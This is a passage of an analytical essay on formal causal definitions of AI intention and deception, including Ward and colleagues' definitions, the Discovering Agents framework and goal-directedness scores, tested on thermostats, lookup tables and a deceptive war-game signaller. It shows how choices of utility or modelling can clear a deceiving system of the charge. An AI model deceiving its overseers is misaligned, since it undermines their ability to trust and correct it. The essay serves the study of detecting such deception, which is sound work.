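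A modeller can also clear the signaller of deception by changing the target's payoffs. If the target gets 1 for attacking after a retreat or holding off after a defence, and 0 otherwise, its policy is still the best available, but seeing the signaller's type would no longer change what it does. The target then has no belief about the signaller's strength, so it cannot have a false one.

A model is sometimes correct to give the signaller a payoff that doesn't depend on the target's decision. In SmartVault, an example that Ward and colleagues adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the 2022 paper, an AI must report whether a diamond is in a vault. It earns 1 for a precise prediction in coordinates that the human operator can't interpret and 0 for a plain answer, so the operator has to guess. Because the AI's reward depends only on its own report, under the later clauses it does not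 intend the operator's decision and so deceives nobody. Under the 2022 definition, which has no intention clause, the AI does have an incentive to deceive, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy.

Under that earlier definition, the incentive to deceive also remains when the war game is rewritten. The definition requires that S influ
ence T's decision compared with some policy that would earn S less, that this influence disappear if T could observe the fact, and that T would then act differently. In the rewritten game, the honest policy still earns less than always defending, a weak signaller would still be attacked under the honest policy, and a target that could see the signaller's type would need no signal.

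The drawback is that the honest submarine has an incentive to deceive even with its natural utility. If it always reported "east", it would earn only 0.5 and the receiver could not track the minefield's position, so honest reporting influences the receiver. A receiver that could see the field would ignore the messages and act differently in the one case in ten where noise reverses them. Together, these facts satisfy the 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive. Ward and colleagues call the definition's generality both a strength and a weakness, and they suggest separating intentional from unintentional deception. A signaller with a constant utility would still have no incentive to deceive, because every policy would earn the same.

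### A lookup table in place of the signaller

Suppose an engineer replaces the war-game signaller with a lookup table of two entries, "strong: defend" and "weak: defend". The policy is the same, so under the original payoffs the comparison with honesty has the same result. The target has the same false belief, and the table, like the signaller, would defend in any case. The table therefore deceives the target whenever the signaller's type is weak.

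The table below shows which clauses hold in the setting where the target is wrong. The last column uses the stricter requirement that S believe φ to be false.

| Case | S intends T's decision | T falsely believes φ | S does not believe φ | Deception? | Under the stricter clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest submarine, natural utility | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Honest submarine, contrived utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
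| Scarecrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if a modeller supplies a suitable response to seeing the farmer |
| Mistaken umpire | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Broken line-caller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer with a real coin, machine that values slugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| War game, original payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| War game, signaller's payoffs rewritten | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
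| War game, target's payoffs rewritten | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lookup table, original payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Sahbane and colleagues say that the word "agent" should apply only to systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A signaller that learned its policy might pass that test. If the target stopped attacking, the original payoffs would favour honesty by 3.0 to 2.9, and the signaller could switch. The stored list would keep defending. But the program doesn't check whether a system would adapt, because it receives only one fixed policy for each agent and no information about whether a learner or a list produced it.

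## Does requiring a system to adapt exclude thermostats and lookup tables?

*Discovering Agents* defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, which sets it apart from the rock in the pipe. If only agents in this sense can intend or deceive, a modeller can't make a thermostat intend something just by writing down a utility for it. (The numbers and calculations in this section are not from the literature unless the text credits them to a source.)

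### Mechanism variables and the mouse

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse gets 1 for reaching it. The mouse therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and with probability 0.3 if it goes left.

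An influence model of this example has variables for the mouse's choice, its position and its utility. *Discovering Agents* adds a *mechanism variable* for each one, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The position's mechanism is the chance of slipping, the utility's is the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the choice's is the rule the mouse follows.

Arrows can also run between mechanisms. If experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and the mouse knows this, going left becomes better and the mouse changes its rule, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for the utility to the mouse's rule. The mouse would also change its rule if, instead, the ice usually carried it the wrong way, so another arrow runs to the rule from the mechanism for the position. If both changes happened together, going right would be best again.

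An intervention on a mechanism happens before the agent settles on a policy, as with the announced lottery in the job-market example, while an intervention on an ordinary variable happens afterwards. In the paper's illustration, experimenters put the mouse in the same grid many times. They change a mechanism by changing the ice in every trial and letting the mouse learn. They change an ordinary variable by, for example, pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial after it has finished learning.

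The paper then gives a procedure for finding agents by experiment. To find the arrows, it varies one variable, holds all the others fixed except one, and checks whether that one responds. It then marks some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if

- V's mechanism still responds after the experimenters remove all of W's effects on other variables;
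- V's mechanism no longer responds after they remove all of V's effects on other variables.

For each terminal arrow, the procedure labels V a decision and W a utility. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule is terminal because the utility has no effects to remove, and a mouse whose choice didn't affect its position would have no reason to change its rule. The arrow from the ice is not terminal, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position had no effect on finding the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese payoff a utility without anyone specifying these labels in advance.

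*Discovering Agents* proves that these labels are correct under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses an optimal policy after every mechanism intervention. Another is that agents rank equally good policies in a fixed order, so they switch policies only when they gain from it. Without the assumptions, the procedure can mislabel things as decisions.

### Does the designer count?

The paper applies its definition to a thermostat by supposing that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching as before, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The paper treats reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, likewise. A trained policy that no longer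 learns is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

A system's failure to change its policy counts against it only if another policy would have done better. In the two-setting model of the thermostat, swapping the wiring so that "off" heats the room and "on" doesn't creates this situation. The thermostat's comfort score falls from 1 to 0, and it keeps its policy even though the reversed one would score 1. Turning the heater into a cooler doesn't, because the thermostat's policy would leave the cold room cold and the warm room comfortable, and no other policy could beat the resulting score of 0.5.

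A model can reflect a designer's choices without including a variable for the designer. The paper's appendix describes a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the utility. The paper finds these labels reasonable, since somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make. But a model that contains only the thermometer and its correctness seems to attribute that decision to the thermometer.

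Whether a thermostat adapts can also depend on when the experimenters intervene. If they announce the swapped wiring before the factory builds the thermostat, the switching rule changes in response, but if they swap the wires after delivery, it doesn't. Both experiments can use the same three variables (reading, switch and temperature), differing only in timing. *Discovering Agents* does require a well-specified procedure for setting each mechanism, so a careful modeller would have to state the timing.

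This choice can affect a safety analysis. Some researchers have proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by making those opinions more extreme. The proposal seems to work in an ordinary causal graph, but once the graph includes the mechanisms, the system can count as trying to influence its users' opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that engineers often fit such models to past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy.

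In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a co-author said that the thermostat "inherits its agency" from its designers, and that a spinal reflex similarly reflects a decision by evolution. They also suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without anyone rebuilding or retraining them, but had only "half-developed thoughts" about how to define it. A reader objected that most people think of an agent as a physical object, and that a device combined with its creation process is not a physical object in any ordinary sense.

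If we include the creation process, the natural rock still doesn't count as an agent, but the scarecrow and its farmer together do, because the farmer would take the scarecrow down if crows ignored it. This seems right for the farmer, but we still don't know whether the scarecrow has aims of its own.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They suggest intervening on mechanisms over different timescales, because a person can adapt to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur. They rank a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human. This avoids a sharp line between systems with and without their designers, but the definitions of intention and deception give yes-or-no answers, so anyone applying them would still need a cut-off.

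### Can the temperature dial stand in for a goal?

Many thermostats have a dial for the desired temperature, and turning it changes when they switch on. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats this setting as a minimal mandate but denies that the thermostat is an agent, because it only compares the temperature with the setting and has no capacity for revision. A modeller could reply that the dial sets the thermostat's goal and that the thermostat adapts when the goal changes.

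To build this into the model, the modeller sets the utility to 1 if the room's temperature matches the dial and 0 otherwise, and calls the dial the utility's mechanism. If the room is at 20 degrees, the switch stays off when the dial is at 18 and turns on when it is at 22, so the switching rule responds to the utility's mechanism. The utility has no effects to remove, so this response meets half of the test for a terminal arrow.

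The switch doesn't meet the other half of the requirement. Suppose an experimenter unplugs the heater and lets the building's central heating hold the room at 20 degrees. Turning the dial from 18 to 22 still turns on the switch, even though the switch no longer affects the temperature. An agent that cared only about the temperature would have no reason to react. The arrow is therefore not terminal, so the procedure doesn't label the switch a decision.

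A manufacturer could get around this by adding a sensor that keeps the switch off whenever the heater is unplugged. The dial would then have no effect on the switch of a disconnected thermostat. If experimenters always break the link by unplugging the heater, the arrow passes both halves of the test and the procedure labels the switch a decision. But this thermostat would still heat the room at the wrong times if someone swapped the wires. This violates the assumption that agents choose optimally after every intervention, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

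### Intention without a utility function

Ward and colleagues define intention directly in terms of adaptation. They represent a system as a *policy oracle*, which maps interventions on a model to the policy the system would then follow. The model doesn't need a utility variable. Their definition of *behavioural intention* keeps the lists of settings and the subset-minimality clause from the main 2024 definition, but replaces the comparison of expected utilities with a change in behaviour. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set that, if fixed, would make the system follow a different policy.

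Alice still intends her plants to grow under this definition, but a system with a fixed policy intends nothing, because fixing other variables never changes its policy. This excludes the scarecrow, the shop's telephone line, the lookup table that replaced the signaller, and the thermostat as modelled so far. A modeller can't change this result by choosing a utility or a reference set, because the definition uses neither.

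The test requires that the system have some way to find out about the change. Fixing an outcome sets it to the value that the system's current policy already produces, so a system that keeps to that policy will observe what it observed before. Alice could water her plants for years without learning that a neighbour's sprinkler would have kept them alive. She would find out only if someone told her or she stopped watering.

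*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this requirement explicit by adopting a version of the definition of agency on which systems would adapt *if they were aware* that their decisions had different effects. A person can easily be made aware of such a change, but an ordinary thermostat has no input for information about its wiring. Observers could therefore disagree about whether it failed to adapt or was never made aware of the change. The paper also requires a system to be capable of representing how its actions relate to outcomes, which would exclude the thermostat regardless of what information it was given.

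Behavioural intention can also be too easy to satisfy, because any change of policy counts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may ascribe intent to any policy oracle that adapts. Suppose an old electric heater is always on, and a tester plugs a second heater into the same circuit to guarantee that the room will be warm anyway. The fuse blows and the old heater goes off. Its behaviour changed when the tester guaranteed warmth, so it seems to have intended warmth. The experiment is flawed because the second heater changed the electrical load as well as the temperature. If sunshine had warmed the room instead, the old heater would have stayed on. But a tester who didn't know about the fuse could easily miss the flaw.

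### Why Theorem 14 needs both of its conditions

Ward and colleagues state in Theorem 14 that behavioural intention agrees with the main 2024 definition under two conditions. The first is that the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. The second is that the system follows one policy instead of another only if doing so gives it strictly more utility.

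The second condition needs a default, because a system facing two equally good policies has to follow one of them. The proof in the paper's appendix makes the alternative policy the default, or *baseline*, which the system follows unless its usual policy yields more utility.

A fixed policy has no behavioural intentions, so by the theorem no utility that meets both conditions can give it an intention under the main definition either. A system intends an outcome only if fixing some set of outcomes would make the baseline at least as good as the system's own policy. If the baseline became better, a robustly optimal system would switch to it, and if the two became equally good, the tie-breaking rule would make the system switch. A system with a fixed policy never switches, so no such set exists.

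A heater that has jammed in the "on" position shows why both conditions are needed. Suppose the room is cold, "on" warms it, and "off" leaves it cold. The baseline is "off". We can compare two utilities:

- *Warmth minus cost* is 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, minus 0.1 if the heater is on.
- *No neglect* is 0 if the heater is off and the room is still cold, and 1 otherwise. A landlord could have payoffs like these if the law fined him only for leaving a flat cold with the heating off.

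| What happens to the temperature | Warmth minus cost: on | Warmth minus cost: off | No neglect: on | No neglect: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on the switch as usual | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The room is warm either way | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The room is cold either way | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Off" warms the room and "on" doesn't | −0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the first utility, fixing warmth raises the payoff for "off" from 0 to 1, which is more than the 0.9 for "on". The jammed heater therefore intends warmth under the main definition, but it has no behavioural intention because it stays on regardless. The tie-breaking rule never applies because "on" and "off" never tie under this utility. Robust optimality excludes the heater because it stays on even though "off" is better under all three interventions.

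With the second utility, "on" always has a payoff of 1, the highest possible, so the jammed heater is optimal under every intervention on the temperature. Fixing warmth still raises the payoff for "off" from 0 to 1, and 1 ≤ 1 satisfies the inequality, so the heater intends warmth under the main definition. Only the tie-breaking rule excludes this utility. When the room is warm either way, "on" and "off" tie, and a system that followed the rule would switch off.

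If a modeller chose "on" as the baseline, the jammed heater would never depart from it without a gain, and it would still count as intending warmth in comparison with "off". The theorem avoids this by using the alternative, "off", as the baseline, but nothing about the jammed heater itself makes "off" the baseline.

Some utilities meet both conditions for a fixed policy if we consider only interventions on the temperature. For example, an action-matching utility always favours "on" and, as the theorem implies, gives the jammed heater no intentions about the temperature. But if we also allow interventions on the utility variable, no utility meets both conditions, because fixing the payoff makes "on" and "off" equally good and the jammed heater still doesn't switch off.

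### A lookup table that imitates adaptation

An ordinary lookup table has a fixed policy because it lists one response for each observation. An engineer could build a larger table that also lists responses for each intervention. In the two-setting model, someone could fix the temperature in neither setting, the cold setting, the warm setting or both, and likewise for the electricity meter. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, including the one where nothing is fixed.

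Suppose the table gives the thermostat's usual policy for every combination except those that fix the temperature in both settings, for which it gives the reversed policy. The device then changes its policy only when comfort is guaranteed in both settings, so it behaviourally intends to make the room comfortable but doesn't intend to use electricity. If the table instead gave the reversed policy when the *meter* was fixed in both settings, the device would intend to use electricity in a cold room and save it in a warm one. In an ordinary house, both devices would behave just like the original thermostat.

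The table would need more entries to handle rewiring. The temperature can be cold, comfortable or hot, and it depends on the reading and the switch, which have four possible combinations. Without randomness, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways it could depend on them. An engineer could work out the best policy for each and store all 81 policies in the table.

Larger models need much larger tables. Suppose a model has 20 variables with two values each. An intervention can leave each variable alone or set it to either value, which gives 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. If the system makes a yes-or-no decision without observing anything first, each entry takes one bit, so the table would take up about 436 megabytes and fit on a phone. With 40 variables, it would take up about 1.5 million terabytes. Interventions that apply only in some settings, or that replace one equation with another, would add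 many more entries.

This construction is not trivializing, because the engineer has to change the system and not just the model. The device also needs an input that indicates which intervention has taken place. Providing that input is much harder than writing a new utility function into the model.

One could also deny that the table is a counterexample. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by how they would respond to changes, so a table that responds in the right way counts as an agent. Someone who thinks that intention requires planning or understanding will find this unconvincing, but then the definition needs a condition on how the system produces its responses, because requiring it to adapt isn't enough. Someone also had to calculate the table's 3.5 billion entries, and would have calculated different ones for a different goal, so the table's apparent aims may belong to whoever filled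 it in.

### When a sensor reading counts as a changed world

An ordinary thermostat can also pass the behavioural test without any new parts. In the model used so far, the thermostat observes a reading and follows a single policy. Suppose a modeller leaves out the reading and includes only the switch and the room temperature over a cold day. The thermostat's policy is then how it sets the switch, which is mostly "on" that day.

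If another heater keeps the room comfortable all day, the sensor registers a comfortable temperature and the thermostat stays off. Its policy has changed because the other heater guaranteed the outcome, so it behaviourally intends a comfortable room. The thermostat's wiring hasn't changed, but the modeller now treats what the sensor detects as a change to the environment instead of an observation within it.

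*Discovering Agents* uses a similar step to show where mechanism variables come from. Its example is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the modeller removes the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merges the two rounds' mechanisms, the graph gains an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the program's policy. When a reader objected that physical systems don't come divided into policies and mechanisms, the co-author pointed to this example as a natural way to divide them. But a thermostat's switch also depends on the temperature a moment earlier, so the same method gives an arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the thermostat's policy.

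The paper's test for terminal arrows can still distinguish an ideal bandit algorithm from a thermostat. If every option gives the same reward, raising that reward from 1 to 2 gives the algorithm no reason to change its choice. But if experimenters disconnect the heater, the thermostat's switch still stays on when they keep the room cold and off when they keep it comfortable. Because the thermostat responds to the temperature even when its switch has no effect, the arrow is not terminal and the switch is not a decision.

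Behavioural intention has no such check, but a tester could add one. After fixing the temperature at "comfortable", the tester would also fix it at "cold". The system can't affect the temperature in either case, so a system that cared only about comfort and never changed its behaviour without a gain would behave the same way in both. An ordinary thermostat would fail this test. The large lookup table could still pass if the engineer included the right entries.

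*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that any policy can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one counts. It quotes a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is which things it adapts to. The thermostat adapts to the weather but not to swapped wires. Specifying in advance which changes a system must adapt to would settle many of these disputes, but someone would have to justify the list.

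Trained policies raise the same issue. Suppose two programs learn to find the cheese in the mouse's grid and then stop learning. One always goes right, and the other goes wherever it sees cheese. If experimenters move the cheese to the left, only the second program goes left, although neither program has changed internally. The second program counts as adapting if the causal model represents the move as a change to the environment, but not if it represents the cheese's location as something the program observes. Ward and colleagues take the first approach for language models by counting a change to the prompt as an intervention.

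### The cost of excluding frozen policies

A rule strict enough to exclude thermostats also excludes many trained systems. Suppose the war-game signaller that Sahbane and colleagues trained is still learning. If someone guaranteed that the target wouldn't attack when the signaller is weak, honesty would earn more reward than always defending, and the signaller would learn to be honest. The signaller therefore behaviourally intends to prevent an attack when it is weak.

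Suppose the engineers stop training the signaller and release it with its current policy. It misleads the target as often as before, but because its policy is now fixed, by the definition it intends nothing and can't count as deceiving anyone. This is awkward for a definition meant to help people check AI systems, because users often receive a system only after its training has ended.

If we include the process that created the system, the released signaller counts again, because different training conditions would have produced a different policy. The thermostat also counts, because its designers would have designed it differently under different conditions. *Discovering Agents* accepts this, and says that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This may be a sensible way to judge a developer's responsibility, but it is less useful to someone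 who has only the finished program and can't repeat the training.

Requiring adaptation also makes the verdict depend on the program's history. Suppose a programmer who knows nothing about the target writes the signaller's two-entry lookup table, following instructions to defend in every case. A training process that responds to attacks could produce an identical table. The trained table, taken together with its training, would count as intending to prevent the attack, but the programmer's table would not, even though both would mislead the target equally often.

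## Does preferring simple or predictive utility functions exclude the contrived ones?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can credit a system with beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the *intentional stance*. Several researchers have turned the idea into calculations, which could give a modeller a reason to prefer one utility function to another. The comfort utility, for example, would suit a thermostat only if it described the thermostat more briefly, or predicted it better, than its rivals. (The numbers and calculations in this section are not from the literature unless the text credits them to a source.)

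### Is the thermostat an agent or a device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description specifies how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description specifies a goal and models the system as usually picking the best action for it. Each description assigns a probability to the recorded behaviour. Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

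Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("start heating if it's too cold") is about as simple as the goal-based one ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

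To apply their formulas to the two-setting thermostat, suppose an observer records five cold readings and five warm ones, and the thermostat responds correctly every time.

- The agent description says that the thermostat aims at comfort and errs at some unknown rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, ten correct responses have a probability of 1/11.
- The device description gives each reading its own unknown probability of "on". Five identical responses to cold have a probability of 1/6, and so do five identical responses to warm, so the whole record has a probability of 1/36.

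The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 0.77. But this depends on how many goals the observer considers. If comfort is one of four equally likely goals and the other three predict badly, the probability falls to about 0.45.

Except for the constant utility, the contrived utilities predict the record as well as comfort does. The electricity utility and the action-matching utility favor the same switch positions as comfort, so each gives the record a probability of 1/11. Negated comfort also gives it 1/11, because an error rate near 1 predicts a thermostat that always picks the worse position. The constant utility gives it only 1/11,264, because it assigns both positions the same value.

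An observer can separate goals that predict equally well by preferring short descriptions. In the most general version of the test, each extra bit of description halves the prior probability. An action-matching utility function has to include the rule "on when cold, off when warm", which already describes the device completely. Adding "and the thermostat maximises this" only makes the description longer. Giving the thermostat the goal of comfort hardly shortens its description, but giving AlphaGo the goal of winning shortens its description a great deal.

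Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid, where the only possible goals were four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable. The triangle also counted as a device when it followed the walls, although an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them. Limiting the goals to balloons excluded contrived ones. If "run in circles" had been a possible goal, the circling triangle could have counted as an agent.

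In the general version, a device can be any computer program, including a planner with a goal written into it, so the agent description can never be shorter than the best device description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs as well as long ones, but the penalty would not count the time an agent description spends planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. An action-matching utility for a 1,000-bit lookup table would then incur a penalty of at least 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the table itself. That would exclude the utility, but the factor of two was chosen to get sensible results.

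### Small systems and lucky accidents

*Discovering Agents* raises two objections to this approach. The first is that very simple behaviour has nothing to compress. The thermostat has only four possible policies, so two bits are enough to specify one, and a description in terms of a goal can't be much shorter.

The second is that the comparison uses only what a system actually does, so it could count a lucky accident as an agent. The rock that blocks a pipe is an example. Suppose an observer checks it ten times and it fits each time. This record has a probability of 1/11 under both the goal of stopping the water and a device description with one unknown probability. The probability that the rock is an agent therefore stays at its starting value of 0.5, which isn't enough to classify the rock as an agent but gives no reason to deny that it is one.

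Accidental fits become less of a problem as behaviour gets more complicated. If one of two actions best serves a goal in each of 100 situations, a table filled in at random has only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of matching the goal in all of them. But a table copied from a good player does not fit by accident, and the test would count it as an agent for the same reason that it counts AlphaGo's network.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers a way to distinguish such a table from a program that calculates its moves. Its measure divides the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. Two outputs are independent if neither helps shorten the description of the other. As the number of outputs grows, this ratio increases without limit for algorithms and approaches zero for lookup tables. The measure needs no utility function, so a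 modeller can't alter it by inventing one. But for the same reason, it doesn't identify what a system is trying to achieve.

### Can simplicity identify the goal?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves could work out what the person wants. They split the explanation of the person's behavior into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and reward are *compatible* with a policy if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy.

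Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. More observation doesn't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest compatible pair, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three *degenerate* pairs are always close to the simplest:

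- a planner that ignores the reward, paired with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with the action-matching utility;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of the action-matching utility.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward. A short program can run the planner on the reward to obtain the policy, and another can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the two programs together take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100.

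This also shows why a length penalty has a limited effect on action-matching utilities. A utility for AlphaGo can be "1 for the move that a planner trying to win would choose, and 0 for any other", without listing every move. That is longer than "1 for winning" only by about the length of the planner, however many positions the game has.

A similar argument shows that reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length of the description. A person who competently pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one who pursues the opposite goal and always gets it wrong.

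For the thermostat, all of these pairs are short, but they lead to different verdicts under the 2024 definition of intention.

| Planner | Utility | What the thermostat intends |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Comfort | Comfortable temperature |
| Picks the worst action | Negated comfort | Nothing |
| Ignores the utility | Constant zero | Nothing |
| Picks the best action | Action-matching | Its own switching |
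| Picks the worst action | Negated action-matching | Nothing |

The result depends on the programming language, because some artificial language could describe any chosen pair with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps of the proof are short. They also don't prove that the correct description of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this, citing the number and variety of human biases. That argument gives little reason to think the same of a thermostat, which has no such biases.

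They conclude that people who judge one another's preferences must share assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Orseau and colleagues make one such assumption when they require an agent to choose the best action except for random errors. This rules out a planner that ignores its goal but still allows the action-matching utility.

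### Scoring a utility by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves out the device description and compares a utility function's predictions with random guessing. Its score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, works as follows for a single decision.

1. Calculate the expected utility of each action, given what the system observes.
2. Predict that the system chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the prediction is random. The larger β is, the more reliably the predicted system chooses the better action.
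3. Find the β that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the system's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

The name comes from the second step, which gives the most random policy that achieves a particular expected utility.

Under the comfort utility, the prediction approaches certainty as β grows, so the thermostat scores log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which make this score 0.69.) If the thermostat errs 10% of the time, the best prediction gives the correct position a probability of 0.9, at a β of about 2.2. The score is then 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1, or about 0.53 bits.

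The electricity and action-matching utilities favour the same positions by the same margin, so they also score 1 bit, or 0.53 with errors. The constant utility scores 0. Negated comfort scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and a system that reliably minimises a utility is as predictable as one that maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a correction that gives any system doing worse than random a negative score. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares a system's performance with the best its abilities allow and is also negative when performance is worse than random. Either would exclude negated comfort, but not the action-matching utility.

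### Limiting what the utility can depend on

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that for any policy, some utility will fit it perfectly, so they restrict the variables the utility can use. The modeller chooses a set of *target variables*, and the score is the highest that any utility depending only on those variables can achieve. Leaving the system's own actions out of the set is supposed to exclude action-matching utilities.

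The next table applies this to the working thermostat and to a heater that has jammed in the "on" position. Scores are in bits.

| Variables the utility can use | Working thermostat | Jammed heater |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the room is comfortable | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature: cold, comfortable or hot | 1 | 1 |
| Electricity meter | 0 | 1 |
| Electricity meter and initial reading | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the result we might want. In the second row, the jammed heater scores 1 because a utility function that ranks hotter rooms higher predicts "on" in both settings. The modeller only had to distinguish cold rooms from hot ones instead of calling both "uncomfortable". MacDermott and colleagues warn that using more or fewer values for a variable can affect the score.

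The meter causes a different problem because it records exactly what the switch does but isn't itself the system's action. A modeller can use the meter and the initial reading to rebuild the action-matching utility without mentioning the switch. All four of the thermostat's possible policies would then score 1 bit.

Even with sensible variables, the most predictive utility may not be the one that produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on policies for crossing a windy grid next to a cliff. When the goal region was four squares long, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for and 35.4 for a utility that the researchers' program fitted to its behaviour. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

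*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the related problem of how specific a goal is. For example, a tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. For the thermostat, the goals "comfort" and "comfort using electricity only when the room is cold" both score 1 bit. Under the 2024 definition, the second goal must be the right one for the thermostat to intend to use electricity.

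The paper also claims that the measure makes any agent goal-directed towards things it can't influence. For example, a mouse looking for cheese that isn't there does as well as any other mouse. This objection is weaker, because the mouse's score is 0. That is the highest possible score in this case, but it still means that the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's behaviour.

### A deceiver that the scores cannot catch

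In the war game, the signaller always defends, whether it is strong or weak. Its original payoffs make defending better for both types against the target's usual policy, so they predict its behaviour perfectly and score 1 bit. The rewritten payoffs, which no longer depend on the target's decision, also predict it perfectly and score 1 bit, as does a utility of 1 for defending and 0 for retreating. The signaller counts as a deceiver only under the original payoffs.

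Preferring simpler utility functions favours the contrived one here. A utility of 1 for defending is much simpler than the original payoffs, which depend on the signaller's type, its action and the target's response. A modeller who chose the simplest utility function that fits would therefore conclude that the signaller did not deceive.

If the signaller sometimes made mistakes, its behaviour could provide more evidence. Defending is better by 3 when the signaller is strong and by only 1 when it is weak, so the original payoffs predict more mistakes when it is weak. The utility that simply rewards defending predicts the same error rate for both types. But mistakes would never distinguish the original payoffs from the version without the target's decision, because each action has the same expected utility in both. The measure uses only these expected utilities, so it can't detect any rewriting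 that removes an outcome from the utility but leaves the expected utilities unchanged.

We have to change the circumstances to separate these models. MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension to future work, but the thermostat illustrates how it could help. Suppose half of the observations come from the ordinary house and half from one where someone has swapped the heater's wires, so that "off" heats the room. The thermostat switches as before, so it makes the room comfortable in only half of the observations. The comfort utility therefore scores 0 over all the observations, while the action-matching utility still scores 1.

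All the observations should be scored together. If the rewired house were scored alone, comfort would again score 1 bit, this time with a negative β, because the thermostat there always picks the position that leaves the room uncomfortable.

A rule requiring the most predictive utility across both houses would therefore exclude comfort, so the thermostat would not intend anything about the room. The rule would select the action-matching utility instead of excluding it, which is reasonable for a system that does the same thing whatever the consequences. But it has the same drawback as requiring a system to adapt, because the war-game signaller would no longer count as deceiving once its training had ended.

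### Inventing the system's beliefs as well

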